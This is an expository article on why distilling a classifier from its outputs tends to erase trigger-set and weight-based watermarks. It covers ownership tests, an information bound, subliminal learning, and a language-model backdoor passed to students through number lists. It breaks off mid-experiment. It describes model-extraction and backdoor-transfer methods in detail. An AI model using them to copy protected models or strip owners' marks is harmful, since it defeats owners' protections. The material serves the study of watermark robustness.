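# Why distillation removes neural network watermarks

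## Watermarks, fingerprints and distillation: the background

A neural network watermark is a secret mark that a network's owner adds to it to recognise copies later. Publishers of images, audio and film had long hidden marks in their files, and Uchida, Nagai and colleagues applied the idea to deep networks in *Embedding Watermarks into Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Owners want to recognise copies because training a large network takes data, hardware and sometimes weeks of computation, while anyone who gets hold of the finished file can duplicate it at once.

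Many networks run behind an interface that accepts an input and returns an answer. Someone without the network's file can still copy it by collecting those answers and training a new network on them, which is called distillation. The network that supplies the answers is the teacher, and the new one is the student (security papers also call it a surrogate, substitute or extracted model). According to *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* (2021), the student should ideally inherit the teacher's watermark. Whether it does depends on the teacher's answers, because they are all that passes from one network to the other.

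### What a classifier returns

Most of the early work on watermarks concerns image classifiers, networks that assign each picture to one of a fixed list of classes. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small colour photographs, has ten: airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck. For each photograph the last layer of the network computes ten raw scores, or logits, one per class. A function with the name softmax then turns the logits into probabilities:

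pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Here zᵢ is the logit of class i, the sum runs over all ten classes, and T is the temperature, which is normally 1.

Suppose a photograph of a cat gets a logit of 6 for cat, 4 for dog and 0 for each of the other eight classes. At T = 1, the exponentials are about 403 for cat, 55 for dog and 1 for each of the rest, which add up to 466. Cat gets a probability of 86.6%, dog 11.7% and every other class 0.2%. At T = 4, the logits are divided by 4 to give 1.5, 1 and 0, and the probabilities become 29.5% for cat, 17.9% for dog and 6.6% for each of the others. The ranking is the same, but the small probabilities are now big enough to matter in training. Every class approaches 10% as T keeps rising, and cat approaches 100% as T falls towards zero.

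The photograph's soft label is the full list of ten probabilities, and its hard label is just the top class, "cat". An owner can return either, but the soft label contains much information that the hard label leaves out. In the example given by Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, a good network gives a picture of a BMW only a tiny probability of being a garbage truck, but that probability is still many times larger than the one for a carrot. Ratios like this reflect which classes the network treats as similar.

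### Training a student

The copier begins by choosing inputs. They need no labels of their own, so any supply of suitable photographs will do, up to the query budget, the number of inputs the copier can have the teacher label. The copier sends each one to the teacher and stores the label that comes back. Then the copier sets up a fresh network with random weights, of whatever size and layout is convenient, and adjusts those weights until its outputs lie close to the stored labels. The usual measure of closeness is the cross-entropy,

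H = −Σₖ pₖ log qₖ

where p is the teacher's label and q the student's own list of probabilities. With a hard label, p is 1 for cat and 0 elsewhere, and only the term −log q(cat) survives. That is ordinary supervised training with the teacher in place of a human labeller. With a soft label all ten terms count, and the training also pulls the student towards 11.7% for dog.

Hinton and colleagues ran both networks at the same high temperature during training and set the student back to T = 1 afterwards. When they knew the true labels, they added a second cross-entropy term for them, usually with a much lower weight. *SoK*, a comparison of watermarking schemes and attacks by Lukas, Jiang and colleagues (2021), classes this version of distillation as needing access to the teacher's internals. But a copier who receives full probabilities to enough decimal places can soften them without that access.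 Raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to add up to 1 gives exactly the soft label at temperature T.

Distillation brought a small network close to the accuracy of a large one on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. Hinton and colleagues trained a large network that made 67 errors on the test set. A smaller network made 146 errors after ordinary training, but only 74 when it was also trained to match the large network's soft labels at T = 20. They then removed every 3 from the inputs used for distillation. The resulting student misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set, mostly because its bias term for the class "3", a single number added to that class's score, was far too low. After they corrected the bias, it misclassified 14. Since the student had not been trained on any 3s, it had learned to recognize them from the probabilities of "3" that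 the teacher assigned to other digits.

Unlike distillation, which transfers no weights, copying a model duplicates every number in its weight file. The copy gives the same answer as the original to every possible input, including inputs that only the owner knows about. Fine-tuning starts from such a copy and trains it further on new data. Yang, Dang and Chang (2019), in *Effectiveness of Distillation Attack and Countermeasure on Neural Network Watermarking*, describe fine-tuning as initializing the new model with the old model's parameters.

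In early work, Uchida and colleagues report embedding a watermark while "distilling" a network, a term that can mislead here. They took a network they had already trained, kept its weights, and continued training it with its own predictions as labels while they added the mark. This shows that an owner can insert a mark without the original labels. The experiment did not test whether a mark would reach a student that starts from random weights.

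### Watermarks and fingerprints

A watermark is something the owner adds to a model, whereas a fingerprint is a distinctive behaviour the model already has, which the owner records without changing anything. Uchida and colleagues mentioned fingerprinting in 2017 as a complementary way to protect networks, but left it for others to develop. The terms are sometimes used interchangeably, and an IBM patent describes its own watermarks as "unique fingerprints". The owner has to add a watermark before releasing the model, and adding it may reduce accuracy. Fingerprinting does not affect accuracy and can be done after release, but the owner does not choose the behaviour and has to show that somebody else's honestly trained model would not behave the same way.

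In 2017 and 2018, researchers introduced two kinds of neural network watermark, one embedded in the model's weights and the other in its answers to secret inputs. They claimed that both kinds were robust.

**Marks in the weights.** Uchida and colleagues hid a string of bits in one convolutional layer, a layer that slides a set of small filters across the image. The order of the filters is arbitrary, since a copier could shuffle them and rearrange the next layer to match without changing any answer. To get rid of that freedom they averaged the weights over all the filters, which left a single list of numbers w. For the layer they used most, the list had 576 entries. The owner's secret key is a matrix X of random numbers with one row per bit and one column per entry of w. To read bit j, the owner multiplies row j into the list and looks at the sign:

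bit j = 1 if Σᵢ Xⱼᵢ wᵢ ≥ 0, and 0 otherwise

For example, if the averaged weights are (0.2, −0.1, 0.4), a key row of (1, 2, −1) gives 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.4, so the bit is 0. The row (−1, 1, 2) gives −0.2 − 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.5, so the bit is 1.

The owner writes the bits by training the network so that all these signs come out as intended. The training minimises E₀(w) + λEᵣ(w), where E₀ is the ordinary classification loss, Eᵣ is a cross-entropy penalty for wrong bits, and λ is a small coefficient, 0.01 in the main experiments. Many settings of a large network's weights classify about equally well, so the penalty only has to steer training towards one with the right signs. With 256 bits in place, the network's test error on CIFAR-10 was 7.97%, compared with 8.04% without a watermark. When the bits were instead written by editing the weights after training, the test error had risen to 10.57% by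 the time every bit was right.

The method can embed a long watermark. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* lists 1,024 bits embedded without error in that same layer of 576 averaged weights, though at 2,048 bits about 28% were wrong. Applying the owner's key to an unmarked network also produces bits, since every sum has some sign, but they match the owner's string only about as often as random bits would. In an example from Uchida and colleagues, 53.1% of them disagreed with the string.

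**Marks in the answers.** The alternative is to teach the network a trigger set, a collection of secret inputs with labels that the owner has chosen and that are usually wrong. Molloy, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Protecting Intellectual Property of Deep Neural Networks with Watermarking* (later papers cite it under Zhang's name), proposed three ways to make one. Gu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Protecting deep learning models using watermarking*, the IBM patent, which lists four of the same researchers as inventors, spell them out with examples:

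- a logo: the owner stamps the word "TEST" on photographs of automobiles and labels them "airplane";
- a noise pattern: the owner adds Gaussian noise, random variation in the pixel values, to the photographs and again labels them "airplane";
- unrelated images: the owner gives the label "airplane" to a handwritten "1", which has nothing to do with the task.

The owner then trains the network on the ordinary data and the trigger set together. The trained network still labels a clean photograph of an automobile "automobile", but it labels the same photograph with the logo "airplane".

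Adi, Baum and colleagues (2018), in *Turning Your Weakness Into a Strength*, took 100 abstract pictures and gave each a random class, so that one swirl of colour was labelled "automobile". They added two of the pictures to every batch of training data. Their marked CIFAR-10 networks gave the chosen label for all 100 pictures and lost no accuracy on the real task. The marked network trained from scratch classified 93.81% of test images correctly, compared with 93.42% for the unmarked network. This kind of watermark is a backdoor, a hidden response to particular inputs. The title refers to it as a weakness because an attacker might plant one for malicious ends.

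Shafieinejad, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Robustness of the Backdoor-based Watermarking in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that a logo or a fixed noise pattern is a rule that the owner can apply to any new photograph, whereas the abstract pictures follow no rule. The network has to memorise these pictures one by one, and the owner can only test it on the same ones again.

### The ownership test

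To test a suspect model, the owner sends it the trigger set and measures the share of inputs that get the chosen label, called the watermark retention. The owner declares the model a copy if retention reaches a threshold. The test's reliability depends on how that threshold compares with the retention of a model that isn't a copy.

Take 100 triggers and ten classes, with labels picked at random. An unmarked model should match about 10 of them by luck. Adi and colleagues measured 7 out of 100 for theirs, and 1 out of 100 on a task with a hundred classes. The number of lucky matches follows a binomial distribution with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, which gives the odds of a false accusation at any threshold:

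| Matches needed out of 100 | Chance that an unmarked model gets there |
|---|---|
| 20 | about 1 in 500 |
| 25 | about 1 in 76,000 |
| 30 | about 1 in 41 million |

A threshold of 30 would therefore be safe enough for most purposes. The rule in Adi and colleagues is much stricter. It tolerates misses only up to the error rate that the owner accepts for the model as a whole, so with an allowance of 10% a suspect has to match at least 90. A model that matched 45 would not be flagged, although luck could not plausibly explain that many matches. *A survey of deep neural network watermarking techniques* describes the general trade-off, which is that fewer false detections mean more missed ones. A report that some attack "removed" a watermark therefore means little without the threshold and the chance level. Retention of 12% is close to chance in this example, but with a hundred classes it would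 be strong evidence of copying. Shafieinejad and colleagues correct for chance matches in their version of the test with an allowance of |T|/|L|, the number of triggers divided by the number of classes.

The binomial sum relies on the labels being chosen at random. If they are, a model that never learned the trigger set has a one in ten chance of matching each label, however strangely it classifies abstract art. This no longer holds when every trigger is labelled "airplane". An unmarked network might put nearly all handwritten 1s in the same class, and if that class happened to be "airplane", it would score close to 100%. With such triggers, the owner has to measure the chance level on several independently trained models. Gu and colleagues write that one query can be enough to detect a copy. Their better argument is that a model that correctly classifies an unstamped photograph of an automobile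 is unlikely to change its answer to "airplane" when a logo is added. But one such change is much weaker evidence than matching a hundred random labels.

A dishonest claimant could query a rival's model with 100 unusual pictures, record the answers, and present the result as a trigger set. Adi and colleagues prevent this with a cryptographic commitment, a sealed record of the pictures and labels that the owner publishes before any dispute and cannot alter afterwards. Their test checks that the seal is intact and that the chosen labels are wrong before counting the matches.

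A trigger-set test needs only the suspect's answers, and hard labels are enough, so the owner can run it as a paying customer of the suspect's service. Checking a mark in the weights requires the weights themselves, which someone who runs a copy as an online service has no reason to hand over. Schemes such as DeepSigns, which stores its bits in the activity of the network's inner layers when it processes certain secret images, also require the weights. Of the eleven schemes that Lukas and colleagues compared, three require the suspect's parameters and eight require only its answers. Even an owner who has the suspect's weights can apply the key for a weight mark only to a layer of the right shape. Uchida and colleagues conceded that a severe change to a network's layout might make their mark impossible to detect. For example, a key with 576 columns cannot be multiplied by a layer of 400 averaged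 weights.

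## Why a student inherits only what the teacher's labels show

*Steal the Knowledge, Inherit the Mark* (Karim, Feigl and colleagues, 2026) points out that the student copies none of the teacher's trained weights and has no access to the owner's key, so a watermark can reach it only through the teacher's outputs, which it learns to imitate. The key is the owner's secret, such as the trigger inputs with their labels, or the random matrix used to read a watermark from the weights.

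### The argument

The case that distillation removes a watermark rests on four premises:

1. The student starts from fresh random weights.
2. It learns about the teacher only through the labels on the inputs that the copier queried.
3. Those are ordinary inputs, and the copier chose them without the key.
4. The watermarked teacher labels ordinary inputs as an unmarked teacher would.

If all four conditions hold, a copier would have collected the same labels from an unmarked teacher and trained the same student, so the student contains no information about the key.

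The first two premises are almost enough to explain why distillation removes a mark in the weights. As Yang and colleagues note, a student trained from scratch has a new layout and training process, and nothing in that process pushes its weights towards the signs the owner chose. A trigger set is a harder case because it marks the model's behaviour, which distillation copies. Whether it survives depends on whether it affects the answers to ordinary inputs.

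Premise 4 requires more than equal accuracy. The marked and unmarked networks of Adi and colleagues were about equally accurate, but equally accurate networks can make different mistakes. If the marked network's mistakes depended on the key, its labels would contain information about the key. The premise allows the two networks to differ, as any two separately trained networks do, as long as the differences are unrelated to the key.

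The copier can know everything else. *Entangled Watermarks as a Defense against Model Extraction* (Jia, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2020) assumes a copier who knows the teacher's architecture, has its training inputs and knows that it contains a watermark. Only the trigger and the settings of the watermarking procedure are secret.

### The same argument as a bound on information

The mutual information I(A; B) is the number of bits by which knowing B reduces the uncertainty about A. It is zero when A and B are independent. Let K be the key, X the copier's queries, Y the teacher's labels and S the finished student. The copier computes S from X, Y and some random numbers, such as the initial weights and the order of the training data, that have no connection with K. By the data-processing inequality, a computation of this kind cannot add information about K:

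I(K; S | X) ≤ I(K; Y | X)

The bar means "given the queries". Premises 1 and 2 ensure that the key can influence the student only through the labels, and premise 3 that the queries alone carry no information about the key. Premise 4 makes the right-hand side zero, so the student is statistically independent of the key.

In the ownership test, the student therefore matches randomly chosen trigger labels only as often as expected by chance, like any model unrelated to the teacher.

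In practice premise 4 will hold only approximately, but a similar bound still applies. Let δ be the total variation distance between the labels from a marked teacher and those from an unmarked one, meaning the most that any event's probability can differ between the two. Training cannot increase this distance, so the probability that the marked teacher's student passes the test exceeds that of the unmarked teacher's student by at most δ. If δ is 0.01, the watermark raises the student's chance of passing by at most one percentage point. But δ is measured over all the labels together, so it can grow with the query budget.

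Both bounds are upper limits only. Labels can contain information about the key that training never turns into an answer to a trigger.

### A network with two inputs

Jia and colleagues illustrate the loss of a mark with a network small enough to work through by hand. It takes two numbers, x₁ and x₂. On the ordinary task both lie between 0 and 1, and the right answer is class 1 if x₁ + x₂ is greater than 1 and class 0 otherwise. The owner adds a watermark: whenever x₂ = −1, the answer should be class 1, regardless of x₁. Jia and colleagues chose weights that do both jobs:

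teacher = σ(R(x₁) + 2R(x₂) − R(x₂ + 2) + 1)

Here R(x) = max(0, x), the standard ReLU neuron, and σ is the sigmoid function, which turns any number into a probability. The answer is class 1 if the number inside σ is positive.

On ordinary inputs every R returns its argument, so the sum reduces to x₁ + 2x₂ − x₂ − 2 + 1 = x₁ + x₂ − 1, which is the correct rule. At x₂ = −1, the second term is 0 and the third is −1, so the sum is x₁, and the teacher answers class 1 for any x₁ above 0.

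They then trained a student on the teacher's labels for ordinary inputs. It came out as

student = σ(0.96R(x₁) + 1.08R(x₂) − 1)

which on ordinary inputs is σ(0.96x₁ + 1.08x₂ − 1), very close to the correct rule. At x₂ = −1 the middle term vanishes and leaves 0.96x₁ − 1. Even at x₁ = 1 this is only −0.04, so the student always answers class 0.

| Input (x₁, x₂) | Teacher | Student |
|---|---|---|
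| (0.7, 0.6), ordinary | σ(0.30) = 0.57, class 1 | σ(0.32) = 0.58, class 1 |
| (0.2, 0.5), ordinary | σ(−0.30) = 0.43, class 0 | σ(−0.27) = 0.43, class 0 |
| (0.5, −1), trigger | σ(0.50) = 0.62, class 1 | σ(−0.52) = 0.37, class 0 |
| (1, −1), trigger | σ(1.00) = 0.73, class 1 | σ(−0.04) = 0.49, class 0 |

It would not have helped to collect more labels of the same kind. Consider the family of networks

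σ(R(x₁) + (1 − c)R(x₂) + cR(x₂ + 2) − 2c − 1)

with one adjustable number c. On ordinary inputs c cancels out, and every member computes σ(x₁ + x₂ − 1), down to the last decimal. At x₂ = −1, the sum is x₁ − c − 1, which does depend on c. The teacher is the member with c = −1. With c = 0 the sum is x₁ − 1 and the mark is gone. Training on ordinary inputs gives the student no reason to prefer one value of c to another, and only values of −1 or below produce the mark for every x₁.

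### Triggers and task inside a larger network

Jia and colleagues also looked for the watermark inside a trained network. They trained a network with a single hidden layer of 32 neurons on handwritten digits, and watermarked it using a white square of 3 × 3 pixels in the corner of some images. They recorded how often each neuron was active. The images with the square activated different neurons from the plain images, and fewer of them, probably because a white square is easier to recognise than a digit. A deeper network gave the same result. They conclude that a watermarked network splits roughly into two sub-models, and that someone who copies the network using only ordinary inputs copies only one of them.

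Yang and colleagues reached a similar view by studying the order in which a network learns. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 photographs and 1,000 random images with random labels. It first learned the general patterns in the photographs and memorised the random images later. In another experiment, they trained a network on handwritten digits while pulling its soft labels towards those of a second model. Adding 1,000 triggers to the training data barely changed how closely it matched the second model on the digits.

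These findings make premise 4 plausible but don't test it directly. A trigger memorised late could still shift some ordinary answers a little, and a neuron that rarely fires on ordinary inputs may fire on a few. The mark can also disappear without separate neurons. In the two-input example, the neuron R(x₂ + 2) carries the mark and is active on every ordinary input, but the student still lost the mark. A direct test would compare teachers trained with many different keys and check whether anyone could tell the keys apart using the teachers' labels on ordinary inputs.

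### The labels have room for a mark

The teacher's hard labels have enough capacity to carry a watermark. A hard label over ten classes can hold log₂ 10 ≈ 3.32 bits, so 20,000 of them can hold about 66,000 bits. The random labels of 100 triggers amount to only 332 bits.

Much of that room disappears if the answers have to be right, since anyone who already knows that a photograph shows a cat learns little from the label "cat". But the teacher's mistakes can still carry information. If the teacher is right 93.81% of the time, like the marked network of Adi and colleagues, each label can hold up to 0.53 bits for someone who knows the true class: 0.33 for whether the answer is wrong and 0.20 for which wrong class it names. Over 20,000 labels, that comes to about 10,600 bits, or 32 times the number needed to encode the trigger labels. In principle, an owner could encode all the trigger labels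 in the pattern of the teacher's ordinary mistakes without losing accuracy.

The early schemes left no trace of the watermark in the teacher's answers to ordinary inputs, because their designers wanted those answers to stay as they were. They used a large network's spare capacity to store the triggers separately from the task. Jia and colleagues observe that this separation lets the owner add a watermark with almost no loss of performance on the task, but also makes the watermark easy to remove. An owner who wants the watermark to reach a student has to give up some of that separation, so later designs deliberately alter the answers to ordinary inputs.

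### What soft labels add

The argument so far has treated labels as class names. Soft labels contain much more information, and premise 4 has to hold for every decimal the teacher returns.

Hinton and colleagues tested how much more soft labels convey than hard ones by leaving digits out of distillation. Besides the student that had no 3s, they trained one on only 7s and 8s. It misclassified 47.3% of the test digits, but only 13.2% after they lowered its bias terms for those two classes. With hard labels, such a student would have learned to answer only "7" or "8" and would have been right on about a fifth of the test set.

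The soft labels of other digits contain hints about a missing 3 because their shapes have something in common with it. A trigger with a random label, such as a swirl of colour labelled "automobile", has no such relation to photographs of automobiles. Behrens and Zdeborová (2025), in *Dataset Distillation for Memorized Data*, tested whether soft labels can reveal even arbitrary facts. They trained a network with 100 hidden neurons to memorise points in a plane, each with a random label from three classes, and then trained students on 60% of the points. On the remaining 40%, students trained on the class names alone were right about 30% of the time, roughly chance, while those trained on the teacher's soft labels were right about 50% of the time.

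The effect depended strongly on the softmax temperature. In a second experiment, Behrens and Zdeborová stopped training a small transformer (the type of network used for language) after it had memorised 3,830 sums in modular arithmetic but before it could add in general. At T = 10, its students could answer memorised sums that had been held out of their own training, and they got all of them right once they had trained on enough of the others. At T = 0.1, soft labels are close to hard ones, and the students' results no longer depended on which teacher they had.

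So memorised labels can leak, which weakens premise 4 for any teacher that returns full probabilities. However, these students trained on other members of the memorised set, which is like a copier already having half of the trigger set, and premise 3 rules that out. Ordinary photographs resemble abstract pictures much less than the memorised examples resemble each other, and in tests on the early watermarks, distillation reduced retention to about chance.

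Jia and colleagues list rounding the probabilities, or returning only the top class, among the measures that make a model harder to copy. The drawback for owners is that both measures also reduce the information that could carry a watermark into the copy.

### Queries close to the triggers

Premise 3 fails if the copier's inputs come near the triggers, even by accident. The two-input teacher shows how far a mark can spread. For x₂ between −1 and 0, the sum inside its σ is x₁ − x₂ − 1, so at x₂ = −0.5 it answers class 1 whenever x₁ is greater than 0.5. The correct rule, x₁ + x₂ > 1, never gives class 1 in this strip when x₁ is between 0 and 1. If a copier spread queries evenly over that region, half of the labels would be class 1, which no unmarked teacher would give there, and a student trained on those labels could learn the mark from them.

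Some extraction methods query outside the task, sampling inputs uniformly at random because a copier may not have suitable photographs. Jia and colleagues expect a careful copier to avoid such inputs for fear of triggering a watermark. For image networks, this risk depends on the kind of trigger, because random noise may resemble a trigger set made of random images but is unlikely to resemble a stamped logo.

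A trigger that follows a pattern is also more likely to turn up among ordinary inputs. The teacher has learned a rule, for example that a white square in the corner means "airplane", and it may apply the rule to anything similar. A photograph with an overcast sky has a white corner, though a handwritten digit on a black background does not. If the teacher's answers to such photographs lean towards "airplane", premise 4 fails and the student can pick up part of the rule. The teacher's training makes this less likely, because it includes similar photographs with correct labels. The abstract pictures of Adi and colleagues follow no rule and do not closely resemble ordinary photographs, so the student cannot pick up their labels this way.

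### Exact copies

A student that gave the teacher's answer to every possible input would also give it to the triggers. In this limiting case, a trigger-set watermark must survive, even if the student started from fresh weights.

For simple models a copier can reach this limit with few queries. If a linear classifier has two classes and d weights w, its soft label p for an input x satisfies log(p/(1 − p)) = w · x, which is one linear equation in the weights. Soft labels on d linearly independent inputs therefore give d equations, which can be solved for w. Behrens and Zdeborová used d = 1,600, so 1,600 precise soft labels would be enough to reproduce the teacher on every input. Hard labels give only the sign of w · x for each input, so they narrow down the weights but don't determine them.

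Premise 4 fails in this example because a linear model cannot store a trigger separately from the task. Each trigger the owner trains on changes weights that every ordinary answer also uses, so the mark is present in the exact probabilities for any input. In the two-input network, by contrast, the number c had no effect on ordinary answers. Larger networks lie between these two cases. When Behrens and Zdeborová trained students with one hidden layer on random data, accuracy on the held-out points jumped once there were enough soft labels to determine the teacher.

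Few copiers would want to reproduce the teacher's behaviour exactly. Jia and colleagues exclude attacks that aim for an equivalent model from their analysis because they need so many queries, and someone who wants a classifier for photographs gains nothing from reproducing the teacher's answers to abstract art. Even an exact copy of the behaviour would not preserve a mark in the weights, because many different sets of weights produce the same behaviour. For example, doubling the weights into a ReLU neuron and halving the weights out of it leaves every answer unchanged.

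### Students that share the teacher's starting weights

Premise 1 matters in an unexpected way, although it looks like the safest of the four. In 2025, Cloud, Le and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student can acquire a trait of its teacher from data that seem unrelated to that trait.

A clear demonstration uses handwritten digits. The teacher and student start as copies of the same untrained network, which has the usual ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits, and its training ignores the extra outputs. The student then learns to match the teacher's three extra outputs on images of random noise. It never trains on digit images, their labels or the ten digit outputs. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step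 Setting*. On average, the students classified 55.28% of the test digits correctly, and individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%. Guessing would give about 10%.

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that explains the effect for a single training step. Suppose both networks start at the same weights, and the teacher takes one small step δ straight downhill on its loss L. The student then takes one step to reduce the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, on any inputs whatsoever. Let J be the matrix of derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights. To a first approximation the two networks' outputs differ by Jδ, which makes the student's step a positive multiple of JᵀJδ. Its overlap with the teacher's step is

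δ · JᵀJδ = |Jδ|² ≥ 0

The student therefore never moves against the teacher's step δ, and it moves partly in the direction of δ if that step changed the outputs at all. Since δ points downhill on L, the student's L also falls, although the student has no access to the data that define L. If the student and teacher start from different weights, their outputs differ for many other reasons, and the overlap between their steps can be positive or negative.

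If the teacher's step had used the trigger set alone, L would be the error on the triggers, and the student would get slightly better at them. But a watermarked teacher normally trains on triggers and ordinary data together, so the theorem guarantees only that the student improves on the total loss, not that it improves on the triggers.

The theorem is local, and *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) stresses that it need not hold once the teacher has moved far from the common starting point. Kitkana and Arora measured what happens over a full training run, which takes thousands of steps. The student's steps pointed slightly towards better digit classification 78% of the time, with an average cosine similarity of only 0.0075 (1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation). When they removed that small component from each step, accuracy fell to 10.14% while the student matched the extra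 outputs as well as before, which shows that the overlap causes the transfer.

Researchers disagree about how much the teacher and student must have in common. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, got 75.16% in their version of the digit experiment with shared starting weights and 9.52% with different ones. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Noise*, also worked with digits and concluded that the starting weights need not match closely as long as the output heads, the final layers that produce the outputs, are compatible. Both results could hold if Li and colleagues also gave the student different heads when they gave it different starting weights. Li and colleagues also found that real digits transferred less than random noise, which suggests that a copier who sends ordinary inputs transfers less than one who sends noise.

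The closest parallel to a trigger set comes from language models. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (*Beyond Owls*, 2026) trained a teacher to answer in French when a prompt contained a female name, and it did so 95.5% of the time. They then had the teacher continue lists of numbers, and trained students from the same base model on about 90,000 of the results. The students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next token (a word or piece of a word). The lists contained no names and no French, yet the students answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with female names, and never on prompts with male names or no name. The behaviour extended to female names that were not in the teacher's training data. An ownership test would easily detect a difference of that size.

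Dubiński and colleagues needed 4.5 million lists when they used only the numbers themselves, the text equivalent of hard labels, and the rate peaked at 17.0%. The transfer was also fragile. In the main experiment, they kept only the half of the lists most characteristic of the teacher, which a copier would have no reason to do. They trained a small set of added weights in the attention layers alone, and when they extended this to all layers, the rate never rose above 1.0%. They didn't test the backdoor on a student from a different base model, but a letter-counting skill that passed between copies of one model did not pass to a different model. That student scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for a control.

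Shared starting weights are still not strictly necessary. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, gave small language models a preference for a particular animal and trained students on number lists from them. They counted the runs in which a student's preference exceeded that of every control, and measured how far it rose in those runs:

| What teacher and student had in common | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs |
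|---|---|---|
| The same trained model | 97% | 35.3 percentage points |
| Initial weights, but not the order of the training data | 47% | 6.0 |
| Order of the training data, but not initial weights | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

Each of these counts was far above what chance would produce, but most of the effect disappears when the initial weights differ.

All of this is consistent with the data-processing inequality, which requires the information to be in the labels. Tang and colleagues found some of it there. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws that had the same overall frequencies and no other structure, and in one family of models the altered lists still transferred 40% to 92% of the preference. The preference changes how often each number occurs in the teacher's lists, though a reader would notice nothing unusual. Premise 4 of the argument therefore fails here,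 and the shared weights help the student recover the original behaviour from a faint statistical trace.

Premise 1 therefore combines two conditions, that the student's starting weights do not depend on the key and that they are fresh and random. The bound requires only the first, which a public model downloaded by both sides satisfies. Fresh random weights add protection by making the student much less sensitive to any traces in the labels. But copiers may prefer to start from weights derived from the teacher's, since this often produces a better student, as Kitkana and Arora note. If those weights already contain the watermark, the bound no longer applies, because information about the key reaches the student without passing through the labels.

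## The first schemes' security claims and the distillation experiments that refuted them

The argument above implies that a fresh student trained on ordinary inputs will fail the ownership test. Yet in 2018 the designers of the first trigger-set schemes described their watermarks as hard or uneconomical to remove. Whether an experiment refutes such a claim depends on the claim's terms for what the attacker may use, how long the attack may take, and how good the resulting model has to be.

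### The unremovability game

Adi and colleagues put their claim in the form of a game, which is how cryptographers usually define security. A scheme is secure if every efficient attacker has only a negligible chance of winning. An efficient attacker is a randomised algorithm whose running time grows no faster than some power of a security parameter n, and a chance is negligible if it shrinks faster than one over any power of n. The game has three steps:

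1. The owner trains a network M and draws two keys. The marking key contains the trigger set, and the verification key is the sealed record of it. Using the marking key, the owner turns M into a marked network M̂.
2. The attacker receives M̂, the verification key and access to an oracle that gives the true label of any input. From these the attacker produces a network M̃.
3. The attacker wins if M̃ is about as accurate as M and fails the ownership test.

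The attacker also knows how the scheme works and lacks only the marking key. One efficient procedure that usually wins is enough to refute unremovability. M̃ doesn't have to miss every trigger. If the test uses 100 triggers and allows 10% to be missed, M̃ fails if it misses 11.

No watermark can satisfy this definition if it is taken literally. The oracle labels as many inputs as training requires, and ordinary training is an efficient algorithm, so the attacker can win by discarding M̂ and training a new network on the oracle's labels. Adi and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker with unlimited computing power and unlimited access to the oracle "will thus always be able to cheat", and they try to exclude this case with a second definition, persistence.

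### Persistence and the proof that depends on it

Informally, a backdoor is persistent if it is hard to remove without knowing the trigger set. Formally, suppose an algorithm A takes the marked network M̂ and the oracle and, in time t, produces an accurate network without the backdoor. Persistence requires that A also produce an accurate network in time t when given any other network N instead of M̂, even a useless one. M̂ then did not help the attacker, who in effect trained a new model.

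This version limits the attacker's running time. Adi and colleagues chose that limit because it is standard in cryptography and because the commitments that seal the trigger set are secure only against attackers with limited time. They mention, but do not develop, an alternative in which the attacker has unlimited computing power but restricted access to the true labels. They also mention combining the two limits.

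They did not prove either version for any actual network. Persistence is part of their definition of a "strong" backdoor, and their main theorem starts by assuming that a strong backdoor exists. It also considers only attackers who take much less time than training an accurate network would. The proof of unremovability then goes as follows:

1. Suppose an attacker wins the game in time t, which is far too short to train an accurate network.
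2. Replace the sealed triggers in the verification key, one by one, with sealed triggers that have nothing to do with M̂. The seals hide their contents, so the attacker succeeds about as often as before. The verification key was therefore no use to the attacker.
3. The attacker can thus remove the backdoor in time t using only M̂ and the oracle. By persistence, the same attacker can turn any network, however bad, into an accurate one in time t.
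4. This contradicts the assumption that t is too short to produce an accurate network.

The security argument depends almost entirely on step 3. The theorem shows that the watermark is as hard to remove as the backdoor, but it doesn't show that 100 abstract pictures with random labels make a strong backdoor. For that, Adi and colleagues relied on experiments in which they fine-tuned copies of the marked network, using as many examples and passes through the data as the original training. This gave the attacker plenty of data and computing time, but every attack started from the marked weights.

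An experiment can refute the time-limited version of the claim by removing the mark much faster than anyone could train a comparable network. To refute the label-limited version, the attacker has to produce an accurate, unmarked network with few or no true labels, however long it takes.

### Claims about cost and about stolen services

Guo and Potkonjak (2018), in *Watermarking Deep Neural Networks for Embedded Systems*, trained networks to respond in a predefined way to any input that carried the owner's signature. In a passage that Shafieinejad and colleagues quote, Guo and Potkonjak defend the scheme's security by arguing that the cost of "transferring learning" is of "the same order of magnitude as the cost of training, if not higher", and that an attacker with such resources and expertise would have built a model independently.

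Transfer learning normally means adapting a trained network to a related task, so the passage may not cover every way of removing a mark. If it is read as a claim about removal in general, it means that removal takes about as much computation as training, and that an attacker therefore has no reason to remove the mark. The first claim is false if an attacker can remove the mark using clearly less computation. The second is also false if removal takes as much computation as training but needs less of something else that training requires.

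Molloy, Zhang and colleagues made a more practical claim, that the owner of a stolen model offered as a service can "easily verify" it by sending the triggers and checking the answers. They considered copying a model through its interface impractical because they thought it would take too many queries. A service running a distilled student that gives ordinary answers to the triggers would refute the verification claim, provided that the student counts as a stolen model.

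### A fresh student with half the data

In 2019, Shafieinejad and colleagues tested watermarks based on logos, noise patterns and abstract pictures. For MNIST and CIFAR-10, they split the training images evenly between the owner and the attacker. The owner trained a watermarked network on its half with the true labels. The attacker ignored the true labels for its half, sent the images to the owner's network, and kept only the top class from each prediction. The attacker then trained a randomly initialized network on those hard labels.

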